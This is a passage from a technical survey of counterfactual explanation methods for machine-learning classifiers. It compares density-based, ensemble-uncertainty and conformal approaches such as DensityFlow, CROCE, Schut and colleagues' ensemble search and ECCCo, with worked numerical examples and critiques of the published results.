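In the two-class example, suppose the noise covers an interval of width 12 and there is one noise point for every five real points. The constant is then log 30, or about 3.4. For the target class, S is 1.36 at x' = 2.5, −0.64 at 1.5 and −15.5 at 10. An ordinary classifier gives the point at 10 a target-class probability close to 1, but the classifier with a noise class assigns it to noise.

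The noise also defines a trust region, the set of points where p(x'|y') is at least τ times the noise density. Tan and colleagues set τ to the ratio of noise points to real ones, 0.2 by default, and penalise the generator by max(0, log τ − S). In the example, the penalty starts only where the target-class density falls below 0.007, a region that contains fewer than 1% of the class's members. The plain counterfactual at 1.5 would incur no penalty. DensityFlow's floor is much looser than the median floor, at least in this example, and mainly guards against extreme outliers.

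### The generator

The generator is a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that gives a velocity for every position and time. The original input starts at time 0 and moves with this velocity until time 1, and its final position is the counterfactual. The penalty on a path is the squared speed added up over time. Moving 4 units at constant speed gives a penalty of 16, while covering them in the first half of the time and then standing still gives 32, so minimising the penalty favours short, steady paths.

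The training loss adds this cost and the density penalty, each with its own weight, to a loss for missing the target class. Tan and colleagues apply the penalty only at the end of the path. Applying it along the whole path gave similar validity but made the changes about 50% larger on one dataset.

The estimator's boundaries may differ from those of the classifiers being explained. DensityFlow therefore queries those classifiers at the generator's end points, adjusts the estimator to match their average prediction there, and trains the generator further. To explain an input, it runs the generator from 30 slightly different starting points and, among the results the estimator accepts, returns the one that changes the input least. If the estimator accepts none, DensityFlow returns the result with the smallest change anyway, so validity is not guaranteed.

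### How many classifiers accept the result

Tan and colleagues tested DensityFlow on seven classifiers: nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, a random forest, two boosted-tree models and two neural networks. They measured validity as the average share of the seven that assigned the counterfactual to the target class, and they also measured the counterfactual's Euclidean distance from the original. On four synthetic datasets with two features, validity was between 0.964 and 0.997.

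The table shows results on four real datasets about income (Adult), blood donation (Blood), reoffending (Compas) and credit risk (HELOC). The rival in each row is whichever of four other methods had the highest validity.

| Dataset | DensityFlow's validity | Validity without the density term | Best rival's validity | DensityFlow's cost | That rival's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.901 | 0.815 | 0.752 | 1.60 | 2.61 |
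| Blood | 0.662 | 0.495 | 0.509 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| Compas | 0.729 | 0.642 | 0.610 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| HELOC | 0.757 | 0.718 | 0.765 | 1.81 | 1.64 |

DensityFlow clearly outperformed the competing methods on three datasets. On HELOC, the best competitor was BetaRCE, which moves an existing counterfactual until it will probably remain valid, judging by a sample of models. Its counterfactuals were valid slightly more often than DensityFlow's and required smaller changes to the input. Some competing methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed for other settings. Two need access to a model's internals, so Tan and colleagues ran them on a single neural network and then tested the results on all seven classifiers.

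Removing the density term lowered validity on every dataset. The evidence is strongest on Blood, where the drop was several times the variation between the five runs. On Adult, the drop of 0.086 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.132 among the runs without the term.

The density may not need to be specific to the target class. When Tan and colleagues replaced their score with the local outlier factor, which ignores class, validity fell by only 0.009 to 0.015 on three datasets and rose from 0.662 to 0.696 on Blood. The loss for missing the target class probably already supplies most of the information about class.

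Validity depends on the noise settings. Lowering the noise ratio from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced validity on Adult to 0.859, but raising it to as much as 1 made little difference. A box too small to cover the data had a larger effect, cutting validity on Adult to 0.662 at the smallest size.

### Adding agreement between models to the density

Kostrzewa and colleagues build the agreement between classifiers into the density model. Their method, CROCE, first trains 40 versions of the classifier on different resamples of the training data. For each training example, it records the consensus s, which is the average probability that the 40 versions give to class 1. It then trains a normalizing flow to model p(x|s), the density of the data at each level of consensus. For a counterfactual in class 1, the search minimises

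Σ|δᵢ| + α · max(τ − log p(x + δ | s), 0)

over both the change δ and the consensus s, which must be at least γ. Here τ is a log-density floor, set to the median log-likelihood of the training data. The user can raise γ for a more robust counterfactual without training the flow again.

Kostrzewa and colleagues describe γ as the minimum fraction of models that should agree, but the consensus is an average probability, which is not quite the same thing. If all 40 models give class 1 a probability of 0.7, the consensus is 0.7 even though every model predicts class 1.

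The objective does not include the classifier. The counterfactual should still be valid because the flow has learned where the models agree, but Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. In their tests, at least 98.8% of CROCE's counterfactuals were valid in almost every setting.

The table shows results for a neural network classifier on HELOC. Change is the sum of absolute changes, distance to data is the average distance to the ten nearest training examples of the target class, and survival is the average share of the 30 newly trained networks that accept the counterfactual.

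| Method | Change | Distance to data | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 1.79 | 0.46 | 65% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 0.67 | 79% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 0.44 | 93% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 3.25 | 0.54 | 98% |

With γ = 0.7, the counterfactuals survived much more often than PPCEF's and were slightly closer to real examples, but the changes were about a fifth larger. With logistic regression, survival rose from 42% for PPCEF to 99.9%, but the size of the change nearly doubled and the distance to real examples grew from 0.49 to 0.59.

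These tests covered only three datasets and simulated retraining on new samples from the same population. The advantage may shrink if the population changes, for example in a recession, since none of the 40 versions would reflect the change.

### Images without an explicit density

CounterFlow, by Sevellec and colleagues, starts from the same constrained problem but approximates the solution by training on real images of the target class, without calculating the density. It pairs each image from one class with the most similar image in a batch from another class, with similarity measured in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. A network then learns the velocity that carries the first image to the second in a straight line. The network takes both class labels as inputs, so it covers every pair of classes. A smaller loss term favors images that the classifier assigns to the target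 class. Explaining a new image only requires following the learned velocity in 40 steps.

On MNIST, 99.6% of the counterfactuals were valid. All of them were valid on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their Fréchet distance to real images of the target class was 63, compared with 115 for C3LT, an earlier generative method. Both parts of the loss were necessary. Without the classifier term, validity on CIFAR-10 fell to 69%. With only the classifier term, it fell to 49% and the Fréchet distance rose to 445, which suggests that the images no longer resembled photographs of the target class.

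A low Fréchet distance does not show whether any particular counterfactual would pass a density floor. Sevellec and colleagues also tested only low-resolution images.

### What the user has to supply

| Method | Auxiliary model | Main settings | Source of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artelt and Hammer (2020) | Gaussian mixture for each class | Number of Gaussians | Median density of the target class's training examples |
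| REVISE | Variational autoencoder | Weight on distance | No floor |
| FACE | Graph of the training data, optionally with a density estimate | How close linked examples must be | No fitted floor needed for realism, since the result is a real example |
| PPCEF | Normalizing flow with the class as input | Penalty weight λ, margin ε | Median density of the training data |
| DensityFlow | Classifier with a noise class, and a generator | Weights on cost and density, size of the noise box | Ratio of noise to real points, 0.2 by default |
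| CROCE | 40 retrained classifiers and a normalizing flow | Consensus γ, density weight α (5 by default) | Median log-likelihood of the training data |
| CounterFlow | Variational autoencoder for pairing, and a velocity network | Weight on the classifier term (0.1) | No floor |

### High dimensions, small classes and rare cases

Tan and colleagues list high-dimensional data as a limitation of DensityFlow, and the noise box may be the reason. If the data span half of the box along each of HELOC's 23 features, they occupy at most one part in 8 million of its volume. With about 6,000 training examples, DensityFlow draws only about 1,250 noise points, and nearly all of them land far from the data. These points give the estimator little information about where the data end.

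One remedy is to let the generator change only the features that best predict the class. On a dataset with more than 160 features, validity was 0.86 when the generator could change the five most predictive features and 0.80 when it could change the top twenty. But the other features then stay fixed even if they should change too. Tan and colleagues give the example of water quality, where a large change in pH would also alter the conductivity, so a counterfactual that changes only the pH describes water that could not exist.

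Class imbalance is another limitation, partly because S includes the logarithm of the class's share of the training points. A rare class therefore scores lower than a common one at the same density. In the two-class example, the effective floor is 0.007 when the target class makes up half of the data. If the class made up 1%, the floor would be 0.33, and more than half of its members would fall below it.

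A floor on the density of the whole target class can also exclude genuine but unusual members, such as those in small groups. Suppose that 95% of the class lies around 4 and 5% around −5, and the original input is at −3. The small cluster is only 2 away, but its density never exceeds 0.02. A floor of 0.1295 rules it out, so the search must move to 2.53 instead, a change of more than 5. Tan and colleagues warn that some meaningful cases are rare and that historical data may underrepresent some groups, and they recommend reporting results for such groups separately.

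Tan and colleagues checked one such group in the Adult data: women, who make up only 15% of people with high incomes. They generated high-income counterfactuals for low-income people, half of them women, and 43% of the counterfactuals were women. They take this as a sign that women can find counterfactuals within their own group, but the drop from 50% to 43% means that at least 14% of the women received a counterfactual that changed their sex.

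They also describe a counterfactual for a 19-year-old woman who has never married, finished high school and works 12 hours a week. In the counterfactual, she is 30, married, has a degree and works full time in a professional job for the federal government. Many high earners probably fit that description, but like the advice to Alice in the first section, the counterfactual is not actionable.

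## Can the classifier's own uncertainty replace an auxiliary model?

The density methods above need a mixture, a flow or some other model of the data in addition to the classifier. Schut and colleagues tried to avoid this extra model, arguing that if a classifier can estimate its own uncertainty, a search for a confident prediction will also find a plausible counterfactual. They wanted to avoid it partly for practical reasons, since generative models suit some datasets badly and take work to build, train and maintain.

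### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from classes that overlap in the data. In the two-class example with class means 0 and 4, both classes are equally common at x' = 2, so more examples would not determine which class a new point there belongs to. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data near an input. Almost no training examples lie near x' = 10, so models that fit the data equally well could make different predictions there, and more data would reduce the disagreement.

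Schut and colleagues use aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as proxies for two properties of a good counterfactual. Low aleatoric uncertainty indicates that it is unambiguous, and low epistemic uncertainty indicates that it has a high marginal density p(x'). The classifier already estimates p(y'|x'), one of the two factors in Bayes' rule, and its epistemic uncertainty replaces the other, p(x').

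The classifier's uncertainty is a rough substitute for an auxiliary model. Schut and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to fall as density rises, and cite earlier experiments with ensembles in support, but they give no formula for converting uncertainty into density. At best, the uncertainty can be used to tell which of two candidates is more likely under the data.

### Entropy and mutual information

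One softmax output cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the classes overlap or that the network has seen nothing similar. Schut and colleagues therefore use a deep ensemble, which is a set of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its M members' softmax outputs:

p̄(y|x') = (1/M) · Σ p_m(y|x')

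The predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty in this average:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y|x') · log p̄(y|x'), summed over the classes

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The average entropy of the individual members estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged prediction leaves the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree and so estimates epistemic uncertainty.

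Suppose an ensemble has two members and there are two classes. The first two columns show each member's probability for the target class.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The last two rows have the same predictive entropy for different reasons. In one, both ensemble members predict 0.5, which indicates that the classes overlap. In the other, the members predict 0.99 and 0.01, so each gives a high probability to a different class. Schut and colleagues use predictive entropy, which does not distinguish these cases. This does no harm if the search drives the entropy close to 0, because the entropy is the sum of the uncertainty from class overlap and the uncertainty from disagreement between members.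 Neither can be negative, so both must then be small.

### Does a confident prediction guarantee low entropy?

Schut and colleagues start from a loss plus a penalty on predictive entropy, and then drop the penalty. They justify this with a proposition: any x' that minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p̄(y'|x'), also minimises predictive entropy. The proof has three steps:

1. Cross-entropy is never negative, and it is 0 only when the target class has a probability of 1.
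2. Every other class then has a probability of 0, so the predictive entropy is also 0.
3. Entropy is never negative either, so 0 is its minimum.

The proof requires an input at which the target probability is exactly 1, but it also assumes that every class has a probability above 0, as with a softmax output. These two conditions cannot both hold. A softmax can approach 1 without reaching it, and a search limited to permitted inputs may not even get close to 1.

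The two minimisers can then differ. Suppose a search over three classes can reach only two outputs, with the target class listed first:

| Output | Cross-entropy | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | 1.040 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.916 | 0.673 |

Minimising cross-entropy selects the first output, while minimising entropy selects the second, which is not a valid counterfactual because another class has a probability of 0.6. Replacing the 0 with 0.001, since softmax probabilities are never exactly 0, changes almost nothing. Cross-entropy is the better choice here, but the output it selects has high entropy.

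The stopping rule fixes most of this. Schut and colleagues stop their search only when the average target probability exceeds 0.99. With ten classes, the predictive entropy is then at most 0.078, compared with a maximum of 2.303. The rule also limits disagreement. In an ensemble of 50, the average cannot exceed 0.99 if any member gives the target class a probability of 0.5 or less. Unless it runs out of steps, the search therefore ends only when every member predicts the target class.

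### Confidence far from the data

For common neural networks, low uncertainty does not imply high density. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the standard result. The units of a ReLU network output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

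Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Beyond some distance, the line stays in one region, so the class scores change at fixed rates. Unless two classes have the same rates, the gap between the top class and the rest grows without limit, and the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. If the gap between two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the probability is 0.993 after 10 units and 0.99995 after 20. Dividing the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays this.

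Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction. Their theorem does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but they note that the same idea can produce confident predictions there too.

Averaging several networks does not remove the problem. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) shows that, under mild conditions, the predictive entropy, the variance of the predictions and the mutual information all settle at fixed values as one feature moves ever further from the training data. This holds for ensembles as well as single networks. If the members of an ensemble all become certain of the same class, all three values are 0, and the uncertainty stays high only if some members happen to become certain of different classes.

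An ensemble shows the same pattern in the two-class example. Suppose it has three members, all with the correct slope, and decision boundaries at 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

| x' | Target-class density | Average target probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 3.41 | 0.335 | 99% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.000000006 | almost 100% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

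A search that starts at 0 and raises x' until the average reaches 0.99 stops at about 3.41, where the density is above the median for the target class. The method therefore found a good counterfactual without a density model. But the uncertainty is even lower at 10, where the class has almost no members. The result at 3.41 is plausible because the search starts at a real input and stops early, not because the ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs.

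With more features, this protection is weaker and depends on how much the ensemble members differ. In the earlier example of the house with extra bedrooms, both features are 0 for the original house and average 4 in the target class. If every member uses only bedrooms, raising that feature to 4 and leaving the floor area at 0 gives an average probability above 0.999, with no sign that the house is unusual. If half of the members use only bedrooms and half use only floor area, the same house gets an average of 0.5, and both features must rise to about 3 before the average reaches 0.99. Members that differ only in their random starting points may or may not disagree in this way.

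Experiments have given mixed results. Schut and colleagues tested whether predictive entropy could separate real test cases in the breast cancer data from random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The entropy of a single network could not, but that of 50 networks with adversarial training (explained below) clearly could. Since they changed both the number of networks and the training, the test does not show which mattered more. Random numbers are also easier to recognise than a plausible-looking house with one wrong feature. *Trust Issues* (2020) tested several kinds of uncertainty estimate, including ensembles, on real medical tables and found that they did not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

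Some remedies require a new or retrained classifier. Hein and colleagues made noise images half of each training batch and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on them. They also searched near each noise image for the image with the most confident prediction and trained on that instead. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, with similar accuracy on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the network, much like DensityFlow's noise class, and proves that for ReLU networks this class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

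### A greedy search borrowed from an attack

Schut and colleagues adapted their search from the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a method for making adversarial examples by changing one influential feature at a time. The user names the target class, and the search repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for each feature, averaged over the ensemble.
2. Pick the feature with the largest gradient among those that are not locked and have not reached their limit of changes.
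3. Change that feature by a fixed amount, δ.
4. Cut the value back to the permitted range if necessary.
5. Stop if the average target probability exceeds the threshold or the search has reached its maximum number of steps.

The published pseudocode has the wrong sign in step 3. It adds δ times the sign of the loss gradient, which moves the feature in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose three features have gradients of 0.3, −0.8 and 0.1, and δ is 0.2. The printed rule compares signed values, so it picks the first feature and raises it, which increases the loss by about 0.06. A working version would compare absolute values, pick the second feature and raise it, which would reduce the loss by about 0.16.

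The published results fit the working version. When the search turns a 0 into a 3, it adds a stroke in the middle and erases parts of the sides, which requires changes in both directions. JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* describes a later Julia implementation, a descent method called JSMADescent.

The objective has no distance term. The search keeps changes small only by altering one feature at a time and stopping early, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. However, unlike the prototype objective, this one does not require balancing several weights.

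Because the search changes single pixels, the strokes in its digits are rougher than real handwriting. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that larger changes, such as the white stroke that turns a 4 into a 9, matter more for an explanation. The method also needs the classifier's gradients, so it cannot explain a model that only returns predictions.

### The settings that remain

| Setting | MNIST | Breast cancer and house prices |
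|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Step size δ | 0.2 | Separate value for each feature |
| Maximum changes per feature | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum steps | 3,920 | 150 |
| Networks in the ensemble | 50 | 20 |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes, with separate sizes for each feature |

Several of the search's settings depend on each other. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, five changes of 0.2 can turn a black pixel white. The limit of 3,920 steps equals five changes to each of the 784 pixels, so the search reaches it only when every pixel has used up its changes. By default, the search returns its last candidate even if that candidate is below the confidence threshold, but the user can make it report a failure instead.

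The target class is another setting. In the MNIST tests, Schut and colleagues drew the target at random from a list for each digit, which left out difficult changes such as turning a 6 into a 2. They also tuned the settings by generating counterfactuals for training images. The method has fewer weights than the prototype search, but it still needs tuning.

Adversarial training adds deliberately misleading examples to the training data. Schut and colleagues shifted the pixels of each training image by 0.15 in the direction that raised the loss, then trained on the altered images with their correct labels. Shifts of this size fooled an ordinary network 90% of the time. Schut and colleagues argue that adversarial training should help because it improves uncertainty estimates and makes a network's gradients follow the visible shape of a digit more closely instead of picking up noise.

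Whether an ensemble avoids the need for an auxiliary model depends on the application. Each of the 50 MNIST networks has about 200,000 weights, for a total of about 10 million, while the all-class autoencoder that Schut and colleagues trained for scoring has about 5,000. Every step of the search also needs gradients from all 50 networks. Schut and colleagues reply that applications that need explanations often need uncertainty estimates too, so the ensemble may already exist. A hospital that refers uncertain cases to a doctor would need such estimates, but a company that uses a single network would have to train 49 more.

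Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation than training an ensemble because it needs only one trained network. The network makes many predictions, each with a new random selection of units switched off, and these are used like the predictions of an ensemble. Schut and colleagues mention this as a way to extend existing classifiers but do not use it in their experiments.

### How many networks does it take?

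Schut and colleagues tested how ensemble size and adversarial training affect IM1, the autoencoder score described earlier, on MNIST over ten random seeds. IM1 improved as they added networks, up to about ten. They think the uncertainty estimates probably stop improving there. Their main MNIST experiment used five times as many networks, so much of its computation was probably unnecessary, at least by this measure.

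Adversarial training also improved IM1 but made the changes less sparse. The improvement could come from better uncertainty estimates or from cleaner gradients, the second reason above. A test that used one kind of network to choose the changes and another to estimate the uncertainty could separate these explanations.

The ablation covers only one dataset, and IM1 is a weak measure of plausibility. A separate test gives some further support for ensembles. On a mix of MNIST digits and pictures of clothing, Schut and colleagues found that ensembles of 5 to 50 networks were more accurate than a single network at the same level of confidence.

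### Does disagreement rise as density falls?

Recent evidence comes from DensityFlow, the method with a noise class. Tan and colleagues used mutual information to measure disagreement among their seven classifiers and compared it with their density score for the target class. On Adult, the income dataset, disagreement rose sharply as the density score fell. On HELOC, the credit dataset, disagreement fluctuated but followed the same overall trend. On both, the classifiers disagreed least where the density score was highest.

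This supports the idea behind Schut and colleagues' method but does not test it directly. The seven classifiers were of very different kinds, so they could disagree in more ways than networks that share one design. The density score also came from a trained network rather than a known density.

A trend over many points is also weak evidence about the points that a search finds. The search looks for an input on which the classifiers agree, and nothing in the objective steers it away from any exceptions to the trend, such as sparse regions where all the classifiers are confident. Scoring the counterfactuals from an ensemble search with a density estimate that the search did not use would show how often it ends in such regions.

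### Uncertainty as a common basis

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier take the idea further in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that research on explanations has produced many makeshift definitions of what makes a good counterfactual, and that most of them can be restated in terms of uncertainty:

| Property | Definition in terms of uncertainty |
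|---|---|
| Plausible | Epistemic uncertainty at x' close to 0 |
| Connected to similar members of the class | Average epistemic uncertainty close to 0 in a small ball around x' |
| Clearly in one class | Aleatoric uncertainty at x' close to 0 |
| Robust to retraining | Average total uncertainty close to 0 in a small ball around x' |

Each definition also requires a high probability of the target class. Similarity to the original input and sparsity do not fit the scheme, because they compare two points. Actionability, which still depends on locking features by hand, does not fit either.

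Unlike Schut and colleagues, Sokol and colleagues include epistemic uncertainty explicitly in their objective. Until the target probability reaches 0.5, their search raises that probability and penalises epistemic uncertainty. After that, it penalises aleatoric uncertainty too. This order makes sense because a candidate usually has to cross a region where the classes overlap, and an early penalty on aleatoric uncertainty could hold it back. One version uses uncertainty alone, and another adds the distance from the original input.

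They tested these ideas on the continuous features of nine tabular datasets, with ensembles of 20 small networks. On a distance-based measure of plausibility, the definitions with an explicit epistemic term did better than Schut and colleagues' objective, which only maximises the target probability. This is evidence that dropping the entropy term reduces plausibility. However, the definitions based only on epistemic uncertainty separated the classes slightly better than those that included aleatoric uncertainty, though aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to capture ambiguity.

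The version based on uncertainty alone scored well on validity and class separation, but poorly on similarity, sparsity and plausibility. Adding distance improved similarity and plausibility but somewhat reduced validity and class separation. Sokol and colleagues attribute the low plausibility scores to the measure itself, which depends on distance. They may be right, but the classifier's confidence far from the data, described above, could also contribute. The uncertainty-only version accounts for distance only indirectly, by rewarding high aleatoric uncertainty somewhere near the candidate, which favours points close to where the classes overlap.

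They compared both versions with four other methods and found the version with distance highly competitive. The comparison is not quite even, because they tuned their own method and two of the others for the best average on the same six measures they report, but did not do this for the remaining two.

Sokol and colleagues also warn that uncertainty estimates depend on the kind of model used. A linear classifier becomes more certain the further a point lies from its boundary, even where there are no data. A more flexible model, such as a quadratic one, could fit the same data in many ways and would be uncertain there. The same counterfactual can therefore be plausible under one ensemble and implausible under another trained on the same data.

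### Training a generator against many models

*AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) replaces the separate search for each input with a generator, similar in design to a variational autoencoder, that takes an input and a target class and outputs a counterfactual in one pass. The training loss rewards a high target probability averaged over a distribution of classifiers and penalises distance from the original input.

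They tried two distributions. The first comes from Monte Carlo dropout, with new random selections of units throughout training. The second is a Rashomon set, a fixed set of dropout selections whose validation losses are all within ε of the best.

The table compares the dropout version with Schut and colleagues' search. Survival is the average share of five newly trained networks that accept the counterfactual.

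| Dataset | Survival, Schut and colleagues | Survival, AVCG | IM1, Schut and colleagues | IM1, AVCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95% | 100% | 1.94 | 0.77 |
| Breast cancer | 66% | 100% | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| Heart disease | 99.7% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Spam email | 77% | 100% | 2.21 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | 25% | 89% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12% | 77% | 1.10 | 1.04 |

The survival rates for Schut and colleagues' search are surprisingly low for a method that looks for agreement between models, probably because Duell and colleagues represent uncertainty with dropout. The dropout versions of a network share most of their weights, so they probably share its mistakes too, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separately trained networks. The IM1 of 1.34 on MNIST is well above the 0.98 that Schut and colleagues reported, which also suggests that the set-ups differ.

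AVCG's results suggest that its generator sends most people to nearly the same typical member of the target class. On Adult, the counterfactuals' average distance from the target class varied between people with a standard deviation of only 0.05, compared with 3.2 for Schut and colleagues' search. Adding noise to a person's data barely changed the counterfactual. Such counterfactuals would be valid, plausible and robust, but they could be far from the original inputs. Duell and colleagues do not report this distance.

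AVCG also brings back an auxiliary model. It uses the classifier's uncertainty in place of a density estimate, but it needs a trained generator, and a new classifier may need a new generator.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) has a similar name and uses similar mathematics but has a different purpose. It starts from an input the classifier is uncertain about and looks for a small change that would make the prediction confident, with no target class. Given a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9, CLUE might sharpen it into either, and the difference between the two images shows which strokes caused the doubt. If the classifier confidently rejects a loan applicant, there is little uncertainty to reduce, so CLUE can explain little.

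CLUE also relies on an auxiliary model, since it searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Sokol and colleagues included it in their comparison as a method for finding counterfactuals, and on some datasets it found none. This is unsurprising, because its search does not target a particular class.

Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, extended the method. They collected explanations within a fixed distance of the original input in the latent space and found that many were redundant, so they proposed a version that returns a set of distinct ones. Another version, GLAM-CLUE, learns a single mapping that turns a group of uncertain inputs into inputs with confident predictions in one step.

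## Does a plausible counterfactual still describe the model it explains?

An auxiliary model can make a counterfactual look realistic even if the classifier has learned little about what members of the target class look like. Altmeyer and colleagues object that such methods rely on the auxiliary model, rather than the classifier, to learn realistic explanations. The counterfactual may then reflect the data more than the classifier.

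The density floor of Artelt and Hammer gives an extreme case, since classifiers with quite different boundaries can all receive the same counterfactual.

### Three ways to turn a 9 into a 7

Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple neural network on MNIST to above 90% accuracy, without any special measures for robustness or uncertainty. They used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. Wachter's search returned an image that was almost indistinguishable from the original. Schut's method, which needs good uncertainty estimates, returned something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, returned the most convincing 7.

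The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so we cannot use validity to decide which one best explains how it recognises 7s. The first two show that the network can classify an image as a 7 even when no person would recognise it as one. REVISE's image does not reveal this weakness, because its decoder mostly produces images that resemble digits.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two properties side by side:

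- A plausible counterfactual is a draw from p(x|y'), the true distribution of the target class.
- A faithful counterfactual is a draw from p_θ(x|y'), the distribution of the target class according to the classifier, whose parameters are θ.

Plausibility and faithfulness coincide if the classifier has learned the true distribution. A single point cannot pass or fail either definition, because even a very unlikely point could be a draw from the relevant distribution. In practice, both properties are therefore scored, and scoring faithfulness requires p_θ(x|y'), which an ordinary classifier does not output.

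### A classifier as an energy model

An energy-based model assigns each input a number called its energy, and inputs with lower energy are more likely. The density is e raised to minus the energy, divided by a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. This constant is usually impossible to calculate, but comparing the densities of two inputs does not require it.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, take the energy from the scores that a classifier computes before the softmax. If s_y(x) is the score for class y, then

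E(x|y) = −s_y(x) and p_θ(x|y) ∝ e^(s_y(x))

Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives back the usual softmax probabilities, so the new reading changes no prediction. But it also uses the absolute size of the scores, which the softmax discards. Scores of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.88, and so do scores of 13 and 11. The second input has an energy of −13 for that class instead of −3, so the model assigns it about 22,000 times the density within the class.

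To draw samples from p_θ(x|y'), Altmeyer and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which starts from a random input and repeats the step

x ← x − (a/2) · (slope of E at x) + noise

where a is the step size and the noise has variance a. The slope pulls the sample towards low energy, and the noise keeps it from settling at the lowest point. With small steps and enough of them, the samples follow the model's distribution. (The formula printed by Altmeyer and colleagues subtracts the energy itself, but the version in Grathwohl and colleagues subtracts its slope.)

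The unfaithfulness score is the average distance from x' to a set of these samples. It has the same form as the implausibility score described earlier, with the classifier's samples in place of real members of the target class.

The sampler's settings affect what the score measures. Altmeyer and colleagues use a step size of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, where the formula calls for about 1.41. Choosing the two separately is common because it speeds up sampling, but it biases the samples. If the classifier's target-class density were normal with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, their settings would put every sample within a few hundredths of 4. A counterfactual at 4 would then score almost 0 and one at 3 would score 1, whereas samples with the right spread would give scores of 0.80 and 1.17. With these settings, the score therefore mostly measures distance from the peaks of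 the classifier's density, so a fairly typical member of the class can look unfaithful. For real datasets, Altmeyer and colleagues drew only ten samples per counterfactual, after 500 steps each.

### Prediction sets as a measure of uncertainty

Altmeyer and colleagues also want their counterfactuals to have low predictive uncertainty, but without requiring an ensemble. They use conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of possible labels. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the basic procedure:

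1. Set aside some labelled examples, say 500, that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the softmax probability of its true class.
3. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.1, and find the score that about 90% of the examples do not exceed. With 500 examples, this is the 451st smallest.
4. For a new input, include every class whose own score is no higher than that threshold.

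If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An input with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 gets a single label. For a new input from the same distribution, the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its sets are larger.

A search cannot minimise the number of labels directly, because it jumps from one whole number to the next. Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, solved this problem for training classifiers. They give each class a soft degree of membership between 0 and 1,

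C_k(x) = σ((p_k(x) − τ)/T)

where p_k is the class's probability, τ is the minimum probability for inclusion, T is a temperature that controls how gradual the change is, and σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The penalty is

Ω(x) = max(0, ΣC_k(x) − κ)

With κ = 1, a set with one label has no penalty. With τ = 0.3 and T = 0.1, the penalty is 0.68 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.07 for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

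The 90% guarantee does not carry over to counterfactuals. It assumes that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A search chooses a counterfactual for its prediction, and *CONFEX* notes that generating inputs this way breaks the assumption. *CONFEX* proposes a method designed to provide local coverage guarantees.

The penalty also depends only on softmax probabilities, so in the two-class example it would be almost zero for an input at 10, which is far from the data.

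### The ECCCo objective

Altmeyer and colleagues combine these parts in a method called ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals. It minimises

loss(f(x'), y') + λ₁ · d(x, x') + λ₂ · E(x'|y') + λ₃ · Ω(x')

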